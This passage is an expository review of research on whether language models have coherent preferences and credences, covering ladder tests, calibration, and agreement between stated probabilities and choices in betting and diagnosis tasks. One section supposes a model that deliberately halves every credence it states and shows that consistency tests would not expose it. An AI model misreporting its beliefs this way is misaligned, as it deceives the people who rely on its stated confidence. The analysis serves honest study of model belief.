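Andrews explains that an agent that satisfies a complete set of axioms for a finite record of choices would pass any further test of rationality on the same record, but that many different utility functions may fit those choices. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, similarly argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes is easy, and that coherent values should extend to new cases. For example, a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

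To test this, they took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and built "ladders" of seven versions, from worst to best. A ladder might run from a poor generator to an excellent one, with the original outcome in the middle. The model Opus 4.6 wrote the versions, people revised some, and another model, GPT-5.5, checked that the order was clear. Of the 146 ladders, 100 passed this check.

They then compared every version with 30 fixed statements, using 20 trials for each comparison, ten in each order. Each ladder and statement give a curve of seven win rates, which are the shares of trials in which the model chose each version over the statement. This makes 3,000 curves per model. A curve counts as fully ordered if the win rate never falls as the outcome improves. Across 16 models and settings, 59.5% of curves were fully ordered on average. Written reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4:

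| Model | Fully ordered curves without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Mini did better than the larger Standard model in both columns, which counts against the idea that coherence simply grows with size. Written reasoning didn't help every model, since GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

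When Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to compare two versions directly, the models chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. The reversals appeared when the models compared those versions with something else.

### Is the ladder test too strict?

A single small dip makes a curve fail, so a coherent model can often fail by chance. Suppose a model's true chances of choosing the seven versions rise from 0.2 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1. With 20 independent trials for each version, random variation alone would produce at least one dip in more than 70% of the curves.

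But Ajayi and colleagues ran their trials at temperature 0, so repeating a trial ten times in the same order adds little information, and most win rates should be close to 0, 0.5 or 1. Sampling noise therefore probably explains few of the reversals.

Temperature 0 creates a different problem, because it can turn a small change in probability into a complete change in the recorded choices. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.51, and a slightly different wording lowers this to 0.49. At temperature 0, its recorded choice changes in all ten trials. Some of the reversals may therefore come from tiny effects of wording when the model is nearly indifferent. We could test this by measuring the size of the reversals at temperature 1, with several wordings of each version. A model might also have incomplete preferences, with no settled view on how a better generator compares with a change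 in tax policy, for example. Its forced choices between them could then vary without contradicting any preference.

In another respect the test is lenient, because a completely flat curve passes. That is reasonable, since even a poor generator is better than an asteroid impact, but it means a model can score highly by responding little to the improvements. Opus 4.6 with written reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, yet a statistical test found a rising trend in only 58% of its curves, so at least 22% passed without a detectable rise.

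Ajayi and colleagues also measured how closely each curve follows some pattern that never reverses, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. The average was 0.932. A fit this good can hide both trivial and serious reversals:

| Win rates from the worst version to the best | Fit |
|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.45, 0.75, 0.90 | 0.997 |
| 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.90 |

In the first row, the fifth version won one trial fewer than the fourth. In the second row, the model always chose the fourth version over the statement but chose the better fifth version only half the time. The measure also gives high scores to curves that fall steadily. The GLM-4.5 base model, which has had only pretraining, had a fit of 0.964 although only 10.1% of its curves were fully ordered. Ajayi and colleagues explain that its trend was strong but in the wrong direction.

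The ladder results conflict less with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering* than they seem. Seven versions make 21 pairs, and a curve fails if any pair is in the wrong order. On average, 40.5% of curves failed. If each of these had only one reversed pair, fewer than 2% of all pairs would be reversed. The true share may be higher, but a model could have very few cycles among randomly chosen outcomes and still often fail the ladder test. Its fitted utilities would predict most choices between very different outcomes, but would be much less reliable for predicting whether a modest improvement to one outcome would change the model's choice.

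### Whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer

If fitted utilities are a model's real values, they should also explain what it does when nobody is asking for its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues partly tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But they were still stating a preference, just without a list of options.

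Zhou and Ackerman looked at the quality of models' work instead. They asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome was near either the top or the bottom of that model's own ranking. Other language models then compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

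The models could have done better work, since entries written with a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time against entries written without it. The promised outcomes also had some effect. When a win would fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent forced choices aren't evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model. They also cite an experiment by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

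A defender of the fitted utilities could reply that the model may not believe the sponsor is real. An agent who thinks a prize is imaginary has no reason to work for it, however much it would value a real one. The weaker work for harmful causes doesn't settle whether the model believes the money is real, because training to avoid harmful requests could weaken that work either way. To test the reply, we would need to measure the model's credence that its work will bring about the outcome.

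## Whether next-token probabilities are credences

Zhou and Ackerman's result would be easier to interpret if we could look up how strongly a model believed in the sponsor. A language model's next-token probabilities seem to offer a way to do this. For example, if a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 as the next token after "The capital of France is", we might take 0.9 to be its credence that Paris is the capital of France.

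But the remaining 0.1 may reflect other ways to continue the sentence, such as "a popular destination" or "known for its museums", rather than doubt. If "a" and "known" take up the whole 0.1, the model gives no probability to any other city.

A model may also split its probability between wordings of the same answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that a model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, the probability that the first token is "Paris" is only 0.5, although the model names Paris 95% of the time.

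Temperature also changes a token's probability. The program raises each probability to the power of 1 ÷ temperature, then rescales the results so they add to 1. If the only candidates are "Paris" at 0.9 and "Lyon" at 0.1, "Paris" rises to 0.99 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.75 at a temperature of 2. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, object that a credence should belong to the model and not depend on a setting the user picks. They suggest using the temperature from training, which is usually 1.

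Even at that temperature, the probability follows what people write. Suppose 30% of the texts that name a city after "The capital of Australia is" name Sydney, and the rest correctly name Canberra. A model that predicts these texts as well as possible gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.3, no matter how much other evidence it has seen that the capital is Canberra.

### What training rewards

In pretraining, developers score the model by log loss. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If "Canberra" comes next in 70% of cases and "Sydney" in the rest, the average penalty depends on the model's probability for "Canberra" as follows:

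| Probability for "Canberra" | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

The penalty is lowest at exactly 0.7, so log loss is a proper scoring rule. But it scores a forecast of the next token, so the resulting probabilities are at best credences about text, such as a credence of 0.7 that the next word on this page is "Canberra".

A model may still have beliefs about things other than text. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a system may need to track the truth to achieve some other goal. Evolution selected people for reproduction, for example, yet people often track the truth. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a language model that learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello. A second program could tell from the model's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing a text,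 whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Representing the board presumably helped the model predict the next move. But the probability it assigned to a move wouldn't be its credence about any square.

### Whether there are credences to find

According to Keeling and Street, researchers who attribute credences to language models usually mean it literally. Many of them want models to report their confidence honestly, and they recognise that a model could produce well-calibrated numbers just by imitating a well-calibrated person. They are therefore looking for states that, like human credences, help produce behaviour.

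Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. Programs called probes, trained to predict from a model's activations whether a sentence is true, do better than chance. But the activations might encode something other than belief that correlates with truth, even a desire. If they do encode belief, they may not encode degrees of belief. Interpretationists would need less evidence about the activations, because they hold that a model has credences if the best explanation of its behaviour includes them.

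Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in language models, so they look for an internal representation that plays the role of belief. They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** On questions where we expect the model to know the answer, the beliefs we decode should mostly be true.
- **Coherence:** The beliefs should obey logic and the laws of probability, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change them.
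- **Uniformity:** The same way of decoding beliefs should work for different subjects.
- **Use:** The model should rely on the representation when it produces text.

Accuracy alone isn't enough. In their earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that other researchers had trained on sentences without negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. To test whether a model uses a representation, an experimenter can alter it and see what else changes. If we push the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, a model that relies on it should stop recommending an umbrella in the rain.

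A next-token probability does not easily meet the last standard. The network computes it in its last step, and the program then adds only the chosen token to the text. The text contains the same "Yes" whether that token had a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. If the model's confidence affects what it writes next, it must do so through the activations that produced the probability.

These activations do seem to contain further information about confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that activations at the line break after a model's answer explained 38% of the variance in the confidence the model then stated, beyond what six measures of the answer's token probabilities could explain.

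### Whether the probabilities ought to be coherent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask in *Are Language Models Rational?* whether a model is making a mistake if its credences break the laws of probability. They say a toaster is arational, because the norms of rationality don't apply to it, whereas a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational. They class models that have had only pretraining as arational too. A belief is defective if it is false, but an internal state of such a model is defective only if it makes the model worse at predicting text. People contradict each other in the training text, so a model that has learned the text well may reproduce the contradictions.

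Post-training can change this by rewarding truthful answers. Hofweber and colleagues then apply Joyce's argument, which uses the squared penalty. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in both a claim and its negation. Whichever is true, its total penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, the penalty would be 0.50 in either case. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative with a lower penalty whatever the facts are, so a system that aims at accuracy has a reason to be coherent.

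Levinstein and Herrmann's point about evolution counts against part of this view. If a pretrained model tracks the truth because that helps it predict text, it may be useful to call the states that track the truth beliefs, even if nobody trained the model to be truthful. Hofweber and colleagues would reply that such a state fulfills its function whenever it helps prediction, whether or not it is true. The two sides could agree about everything inside the model and still disagree about whether a belief must aim at truth.

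Post-training doesn't completely settle the question either. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters may reward what they think is true rather than what is true. They add that a chatbot with contradictory beliefs may be irrational, or may have faithfully learned contradictory training text. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to control how contradictory the training text is.

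### From tokens to propositions

We can reduce the problem of unrelated continuations by asking a yes-or-no question. Suppose we ask, "Is it the case that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" The model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60, other ways of agreeing 0.12, all ways of denying it 0.08, and everything else 0.20. We could then calculate a credence in several ways:

| Rule | Calculation | Credence |
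|---|---|---|
| Count only "Yes" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Count every way of agreeing | 0.60 + 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Divide agreement by agreement plus denial | 0.72 ÷ 0.80 | 0.90 |

Hofweber and colleagues propose the last rule, as part of what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. They count longer phrases such as "I couldn't agree more" as well as single tokens. Keeling and Street reject all three rules. They argue that counting only "Yes" ignores "Sure" and "Absolutely", and that adding up the probabilities of every way of agreeing still leaves the credence too low, because irrelevant tokens such as "triangle" get some of the probability.

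Dividing the probability of agreement by the combined probability of agreement and denial solves that problem, but it also discards answers such as "Probably" and "Unlikely", which do express an attitude to the claim. Suppose a model assigns 0.09 to "Yes", 0.01 to "No" and 0.90 to "Probably". The rule yields a credence of 0.9, and it would yield the same credence if "Unlikely" replaced "Probably". Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedged answers so that they can check whether a model outputs "I'm certain" only when its credence is high. This is a good reason to measure credence separately from stated confidence, but leaving out hedged answers makes the rule unreliable for a model that nearly always hedges.

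Keeling and Street add that "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can produce different probabilities, and we have no obvious reason to prefer one wording. Hofweber and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition fails for a model that has learned to lie.

Another method lets the model answer in its own words, then counts together answers that mean the same thing. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning, usually with the help of another language model. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. In the Paris example, this share would be about 0.95, the sum of the three wordings' probabilities.

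### Calibration before and after post-training

If token probabilities were credences about the world, we might expect them to match how often the model is right. To test this, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave models a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". The probability that a 52-billion-parameter model assigned to "True" was well calibrated. Models post-trained with human feedback seemed very poorly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. With two options, that temperature turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86. So the training temperature may be the wrong one to use if we want a post-trained model's probabilities to match its accuracy.

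*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, among other papers, for the same pattern, in which pretrained models are generally well calibrated about the next token and post-training makes their calibration much worse.

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose that when a model gives 70% of its probability to one answer, that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could reduce its log loss by lowering the probability of every wording of that answer. Pretraining should make such an easy improvement, provided that the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no improvements of this kind remain. They only assume that pretraining makes these improvements, though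 the assumption is plausible.

They tested the explanation in more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pretrained models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even the smallest. Post-trained models were often overconfident. One comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and a version trained further on example conversations, still with log loss, were better calibrated than a version also trained to favour more highly rated answers.

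Written reasoning also worsened calibration in mathematics, because a model often can't predict its answer before working through the problem. On school-level problems, pretrained models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many samples gave other answers, so the share giving the most common one was too low to serve as a credence in it.

Good calibration wouldn't prove that the probabilities are credences about the world. The theory is about how well the probabilities match the answers that appear in text. In a trivia dataset these are the correct answers, but a model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.3 when "Sydney" is the answer in 30% of texts is perfectly calibrated about text, even if that answer is wrong.

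### Two measures that disagree

A post-trained model can also state a probability in words. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that the stated probabilities of ChatGPT and GPT-4 were better calibrated than their token probabilities.

More recent work suggests that such comparisons depend heavily on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked five open models for their best guess and the probability that it was correct. They kept each guess and its stated probability fixed and measured the guess's token probability after different prompts, using the geometric mean for guesses of several tokens. The token probability averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the guess. Changing the prompt reversed whether the stated probability or the token probability was better calibrated in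 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

Much of this may be an effect of wording. A chatbot given a bare question tends to start a full sentence, so a one-word answer gets a low probability. Kim and Kang found that telling the model to give only a short guess accounted for most of the difference. But the prompt also affected how well token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong guess were picked at random, the right one had the higher token probability 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% after the original prompt. For stated probabilities, the figure was 70%.

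A model's first-token probabilities and the probabilities it states can err in opposite directions. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked the model Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text, and separately whether it didn't. The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1. On average, they added up to about 0.74 when measured from the first token and 1.05 when the model stated them. The stated probabilities were also coarse, with 70% of them either 0.05 or 0.95. The two measures would therefore give an experimenter different credences for this model, and neither is obviously the right one.

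### When the token is a choice

Some of these results make more sense if we treat answering "Yes" as a choice. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in some claim and gets a point for each correct answer. If it always answers "Yes", it can expect 0.7 points per answer. If it answers "Yes" 70% of the time and "No" otherwise, it can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Training that rewards correct answers therefore pushes the probability of "Yes" towards 1, even if the credence stays at 0.7. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise say that we should expect training that maximizes reward to produce overconfidence. Post-training may turn the probability of "Yes" from a forecast of text into the frequency of a choice.

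The difference is clearer with a bet. Say a model has a credence of 0.4 that there is a dust storm on Mars, and must choose between A, 100 points if there is a storm, and B, a certain number of points. It values A at 40 points on average, but this value varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 10 points. The probability of the token "A" then depends on what B offers:

| Points for certain | Probability of "A" at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 |
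|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 45 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

The model's credence is 0.4 in every row. An experimenter who looked only at the first row and treated the probability of "A" as a credence would conclude that the model's credence in a storm was close to 1. As in the chatbot version of Ramsey's method, the credence comes from the payment at which "A" and "B" are equally likely, here 40 points. Temperature doesn't affect that payment, because two equal probabilities stay equal when raised to the same power, but a tendency to pick whichever option comes first would still affect it.

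## Testing stated probabilities against bets and medical decisions

Measuring a model's credence with bets takes many questions, but asking it for a probability takes only one. We could use the stated probability instead if the model's choices agreed with it. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski et al., 2025) tested whether choices and stated probabilities agree in seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

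The prompts described a prediction market, where the price of a bet works like a probability. If the price of "Yes" is 0.454, a bettor pays $45.40 to receive $100 if the answer is yes. Anyone with a credence above 0.454 should bet on "Yes", even if they think "No" is more likely. How much they should bet depends on their utility for money. A bettor who maximizes expected money should stake everything. If utility is the logarithm of money, a bettor with $100 and a credence of 0.554 should stake 100 × (0.554 − 0.454) ÷ (1 − 0.454), or about $18.30. The prompts specified which of these two utilities the models should use.

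Pal and colleagues first had the models bet on a fair coin in a market that priced heads at 0.25 or 0.75, and six of the seven always took the right side. They then used Metaculus forecasting questions that opened after the models' training data ended, measuring each model's confidence with one prompt and asking for its bet with another. No model bet in line with its confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against theirs in most cases. Under logarithmic utility, most models would have been closer to the best amount if they had bet nothing.

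The bets weren't random, because each model mostly chose the same side under both utilities. Consistent bets that disagree with the stated confidence might come from a second credence, from a habit such as backing the favourite, or from the market price, which appeared only in the betting prompt. A forecaster who would have said 0.3 may reasonably reconsider on learning that the market is at 0.454. Moving part of the way towards the market price wouldn't change which side they should bet on, but moving all the way would leave them no reason to prefer either side. So these bets don't prove that a model acts against what it believes at the moment of betting.

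Two other experiments were less strict tests. In one, models could use a search tool on trivia questions if they were unsure of the answer. No particular level of confidence counts as "unsure", so Pal and colleagues only checked whether models searched less often as their confidence rose. Most did, moderately, but for some combinations of model and confidence measure there was no relationship. In the other, a user challenged the model's answer, and a consistent model should have defended its confident answers more often than its unsure ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did best, while the Gemini models did no better than much smaller ones.

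Better-calibrated models weren't reliably more consistent. The correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 across the experiments, which is hard to distinguish from zero with only seven models. This isn't very surprising, since a model could state well-calibrated probabilities without using them to make decisions.

### A near-rational agent with unknown utilities

Pal and colleagues could calculate the best bet because they had specified the utilities, but usually nobody has. If a medical chatbot doesn't ask a patient more questions, it may be too sure of its diagnosis, or it may think that asking would burden the patient. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) work out what we can test about a model's stated probabilities without knowing its utilities.

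They start with an agent that is only roughly rational. It has a credence that the patient is ill, and a utility for each combination of an action and the truth. A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the highest expected utility. This agent instead gives each action some chance *q*, and picks the chances that maximize

(the sum of each action's chance × its expected utility) − C(*q*)

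C is a smoothing term that usually penalizes putting all the probability on one action. It must be strictly convex, meaning that its value for a mixture of two different probability distributions is less than the corresponding average of its values for each.

Suppose a correct diagnosis is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0, and C is 0.2 times the sum of each diagnosis's chance of being chosen multiplied by the natural logarithm of that chance. The agent then diagnoses illness 50% of the time when its credence in illness is 0.5, 88% of the time when it is 0.7, and 98% of the time when it is 0.9. Other choices of C describe other kinds of agent, including those in the random utility models that researchers fit to forced choices, and an agent that is reluctant to depart from a default way of behaving.

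The utilities can't depend directly on the description of the patient. Otherwise we could explain any diagnosis by supposing that the agent likes to give that diagnosis to patients who fit that description, whatever it believes. Wilder, who co-wrote the study, made the same point about bizarre preferences in his essay.

### What the stated probability has to do

The sufficiency condition is that once we know the stated probability, knowing the model's action doesn't help us predict whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model states 0.3 for 100 patients, of whom 30 are ill. It diagnoses the illness in 50 patients, 21 of whom are ill, and not in the other 50, 9 of whom are ill. The stated probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the model picks out the ill patients better than someone could who knew only that each had a 0.3 chance of illness. A near-rational agent with a credence of 0.3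 in every case might diagnose some patients and not others, but only at random, and random choices can't favour the patients who are ill. So 0.3 can't have been the model's credence for all of them.

The condition doesn't require the model's stated probabilities to be accurate. If only 10 of the 100 patients were ill, five in each group, the stated 0.3 would be inaccurate but the model would still pass.

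The monotonicity condition requires the model's choices to shift in only one direction as the stated probability rises. With two actions, the share of patients the model diagnoses has to keep rising or keep falling. A falling share is allowed because the test assumes nothing about utilities, and an agent might want to be wrong. If the share rose from 20% to 60% and then fell to 40%, no utilities would explain it.

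With more actions, we give each one a score, which is how much more it is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. The average score of the model's choices must never fall as the stated probability rises. We don't know the scores, so we look for any that work. Suppose the model can also defer, which means declining to make a diagnosis:

| Stated probability | Says healthy | Defers | Says ill | Average score |
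|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Medium | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.35 |
| High | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.70 |

The last column uses scores of 0 for "healthy", 0.5 for deferring and 1 for "ill". Deferring becomes more common and then less so, but the average score rises throughout, so these choices pass.

We can see why a near-rational agent must behave this way by comparing its choices at a low credence and at a high one. At each credence, the agent does at least as well with the chances it uses there as it would with the chances it uses at the other, after subtracting the smoothing cost of each. When we add the two comparisons, each smoothing cost appears once on each side and cancels, so swapping the two sets of chances couldn't raise the agent's total expected utility. The higher credence must therefore go with the choices that are worth relatively more if the patient is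 ill.

Yamin and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose a model's answers meet both conditions. We can then invent an agent whose credence always equals the stated probability. A theorem by the mathematician R. Tyrrell Rockafellar guarantees that some convex smoothing term makes the model's observed choices the best ones for this agent. The agent's choices depend only on the stated probability, and by the sufficiency condition, the truth about the patient makes no further difference to the model's choices either. So the agent produces every combination of stated probability, action and truth exactly as often as the model does. No further test on records of this kind could tell them apart, unless we assumed something about the utilities. (The match with the original definition isn't quite exact, because the smoothing term in this proof need not be strictly convex.)

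### Four models and four diagnoses

Yamin and colleagues tested what they count as four models: GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The tasks were to diagnose structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and colic in crying infants. The researchers used real patient data for the first two tasks and networks of probabilities that a pediatrics expert had built for the others. Each task had 200 cases with five repetitions.

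A prompt might describe a man aged 50 to 69, in hospital, with one abnormality on his heart tracing. In one context, the model stated the probability of disease. In a separate context, it said whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. The researchers translated these answers into a diagnosis of illness, a diagnosis of health, or a deferral. Because the contexts were separate, the model couldn't read its earlier number and act on it.

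All 16 pairs of model and task failed the sufficiency condition. To measure how badly, Yamin and colleagues trained one program to predict the truth from the stated probability, and another to predict it from the stated probability and the model's action. The table shows how much the action reduced the squared error of the predictions. It also shows in how many tasks the choices were strictly monotone, meaning that the average score clearly rose whenever the choices changed:

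| Model | Average reduction in error | Strictly monotone tasks, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 |

The reduction varied widely between tasks. For DeepSeek R1, it was 22% on heart disease, but on crying infants the action made the predictions slightly worse. The improvement was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 pairs. So although a statistical test detected a failure in every pair, many of the failures would make little difference to someone who used the stated probability to predict illness.

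Poor calibration doesn't explain the failures. Yamin and colleagues adjusted the stated probabilities to match how often patients were ill, and all 16 pairs still failed. This adjustment doesn't help when a model states 0.3 for two groups of patients but treats them differently, because both groups get the same new number, such as 0.2.

But I think noise may explain some of them. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, its stated probabilities had a standard deviation of about 0.10 on average. Suppose its credence is 0.5 but it happens to state 0.4. Its action still reflects the 0.5, so the action adds information even though the model withheld nothing. Rounding would have a similar effect. An experimenter could reduce the noise by inferring a credence from many answers. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a study of such latent beliefs, finds that stated probabilities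 are relatively good measures of belief, especially for highly capable models.

The models did better on monotonicity. Nine pairs were strictly monotone, six were consistent with choices that never moved in the wrong direction, and only one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, clearly violated the condition, though by a small margin. Llama's choices about crying infants followed its stated probabilities more steadily than any other pair's, but they also had the strongest statistical link to the truth after accounting for those probabilities. Stated probabilities can therefore predict a model's choices well and still leave out much of what those choices reflect.

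### Why a pass would not rule out lying

Suppose a model believes what a good doctor would believe, but halves every credence before stating it. If it thinks a patient is 80% likely to be ill, it states a probability of 40%. Doubling the stated number recovers the credence, so the action adds no further information and the sufficiency condition holds. The choices also rise steadily with the stated number, so the monotonicity condition holds too.

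The lie would lead us to the wrong utilities instead. If the model considers a missed illness and a false alarm equally bad, it starts to diagnose illness at a credence of 0.5, which it states as 0.25. As with the walker without an umbrella, an interpreter who trusts the wrong credence will infer the wrong utilities, in this case that the model considers a missed illness three times as bad as a false alarm. Comparing the stated probabilities with how often patients are actually ill would show that they are too low, but an honest model could also underestimate the probability of illness.

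### Choices with stated costs

If we tell the model how bad each error is, the interpreter no longer has to guess the model's utilities. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using tables of past cases. Each case had up to five yes-or-no features and a positive or negative outcome. A model stated the probability that a new case was positive and, in separate contexts, chose a label for it under nine sets of costs. For example, if a false positive costs 3 and a false negative costs 7, the positive label has the lower expected cost when the credence is above 0.3. The thresholds for the nine sets were 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9.

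A model with a steady credence should choose the positive label at low thresholds and switch once to the negative label. If it switches between 0.3 and 0.4, its revealed credence is in that range. Some models switched back and forth, so their choices revealed no single credence. The table shows how often the nine choices were consistent:

| Model | No features | One feature | Three features | Five features |
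|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 85% | 82% | 90% | 84% |
| Llama 4, with reasoning | 100% | 94% | 88% | 56% |
| Qwen 3.6, no reasoning | 71% | 59% | 45% | 45% |

Even Qwen's choices were far from random. Only 10 of the 512 possible sequences of nine choices are consistent, so a model that chose at random would produce a consistent sequence about 2% of the time.

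Sun and colleagues compared the switch point with the stated probability in cases where the choices were consistent. The two were close for the top three models in the table and further apart for the others. This comparison makes the weaker models look better than they are, because it leaves out the cases in which they had no single switch point.

A mismatch could mean that the model acts on a credence it didn't state, or that it can't work out which label has the lower expected cost. To find out which, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 its own stated probability without the table of cases and asked it to choose a label. With medium reasoning, it chose the label its stated probability implied every time, compared with 98.4% of the time when it worked from the table. Without reasoning, it did so 87.7% of the time with the probability and 87.0% with the table. Supplying the probability barely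 helped there, so most of the errors without reasoning probably came from misapplying the costs rather than from a hidden credence.

The reasoning models' agreement is also less impressive than it looks. As with Ramsey's bets, a model that reasons in writing can make an estimate and then calculate its choice from it. The agreement shows only that the model reaches nearly the same estimate in separate contexts, which it could do here by counting rows in a table.

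Training can also improve stated probabilities and choices separately. Sun and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to forecast hail. They measured its regret, which is how much more expected loss its choices led to than the best choices would have, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewarding good choices reduced regret by 0.184, but reduced the part due to inaccurate stated probabilities by only 0.020. Rewarding accurate probabilities reduced that part by 0.125. Total regret then fell by 0.111 when the model chose straight after stating its probability, but by only 0.024 when it chose in a separate context. If a single credence had produced both the statements and the choices, improving one should have done more to improve the other.

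### Changing a model's confidence from the inside

Confidence and choice could agree perfectly without one producing the other, since both might depend on something else, such as how familiar the question looks. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations to test whether its confidence affects its choices.

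The researchers first asked four models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each, and recorded both the token probability of the chosen answer and the model's stated confidence in it. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Low confidence in the first round predicted abstaining in the second, and its effect was roughly ten times as large as those of the alternative explanations they tested.

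For the causal test, the researchers averaged Gemma 3 27B's activations separately over 25 questions on which it was confident and 25 on which it wasn't, then took the difference between the two averages. Adding a small multiple of this difference to the activations on new questions made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more. This test comes closer than the tests on outputs to meeting Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use.

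However, Kumaran and colleagues counted the model as confident on a question when the probability of its best answer was far above the probability of abstaining. The difference they added may therefore represent readiness to answer as well as confidence that the answer is true. If adding it also changed the model's bets on those questions, we would have much better evidence that it had altered a credence.

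In a final experiment, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold, and the models used their confidence to follow this rule. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was informative, but that they kept answering even when wrong answers carried heavy penalties. The two results are compatible if models can apply a threshold they are given but are bad at working one out from the penalties.

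Kumaran and colleagues also found that stated confidence helped predict abstaining even after they controlled for token probabilities, although it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The activations just before the answer contained more information about confidence than either measure. If models make medical decisions in a similar way, their actions could reflect some of this extra information, which would help explain why every model in Yamin and colleagues' study failed the sufficiency condition.

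## Inferring one degree of belief from sixteen answers

Yamin and colleagues treated the probability a model stated as its credence, so noise in that number could look like a conflict with the model's choices. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder (2026) instead suppose that the credence is a hidden number between 0 and 1 that underlies everything a model says and chooses about a case, and that each answer reflects it with some noise. They then check whether an estimate of this number based on some of the answers can predict the others. This is the most direct test so far of whether attributing a credence to a language model helps to predict what it does.

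### Sixteen questions about each case

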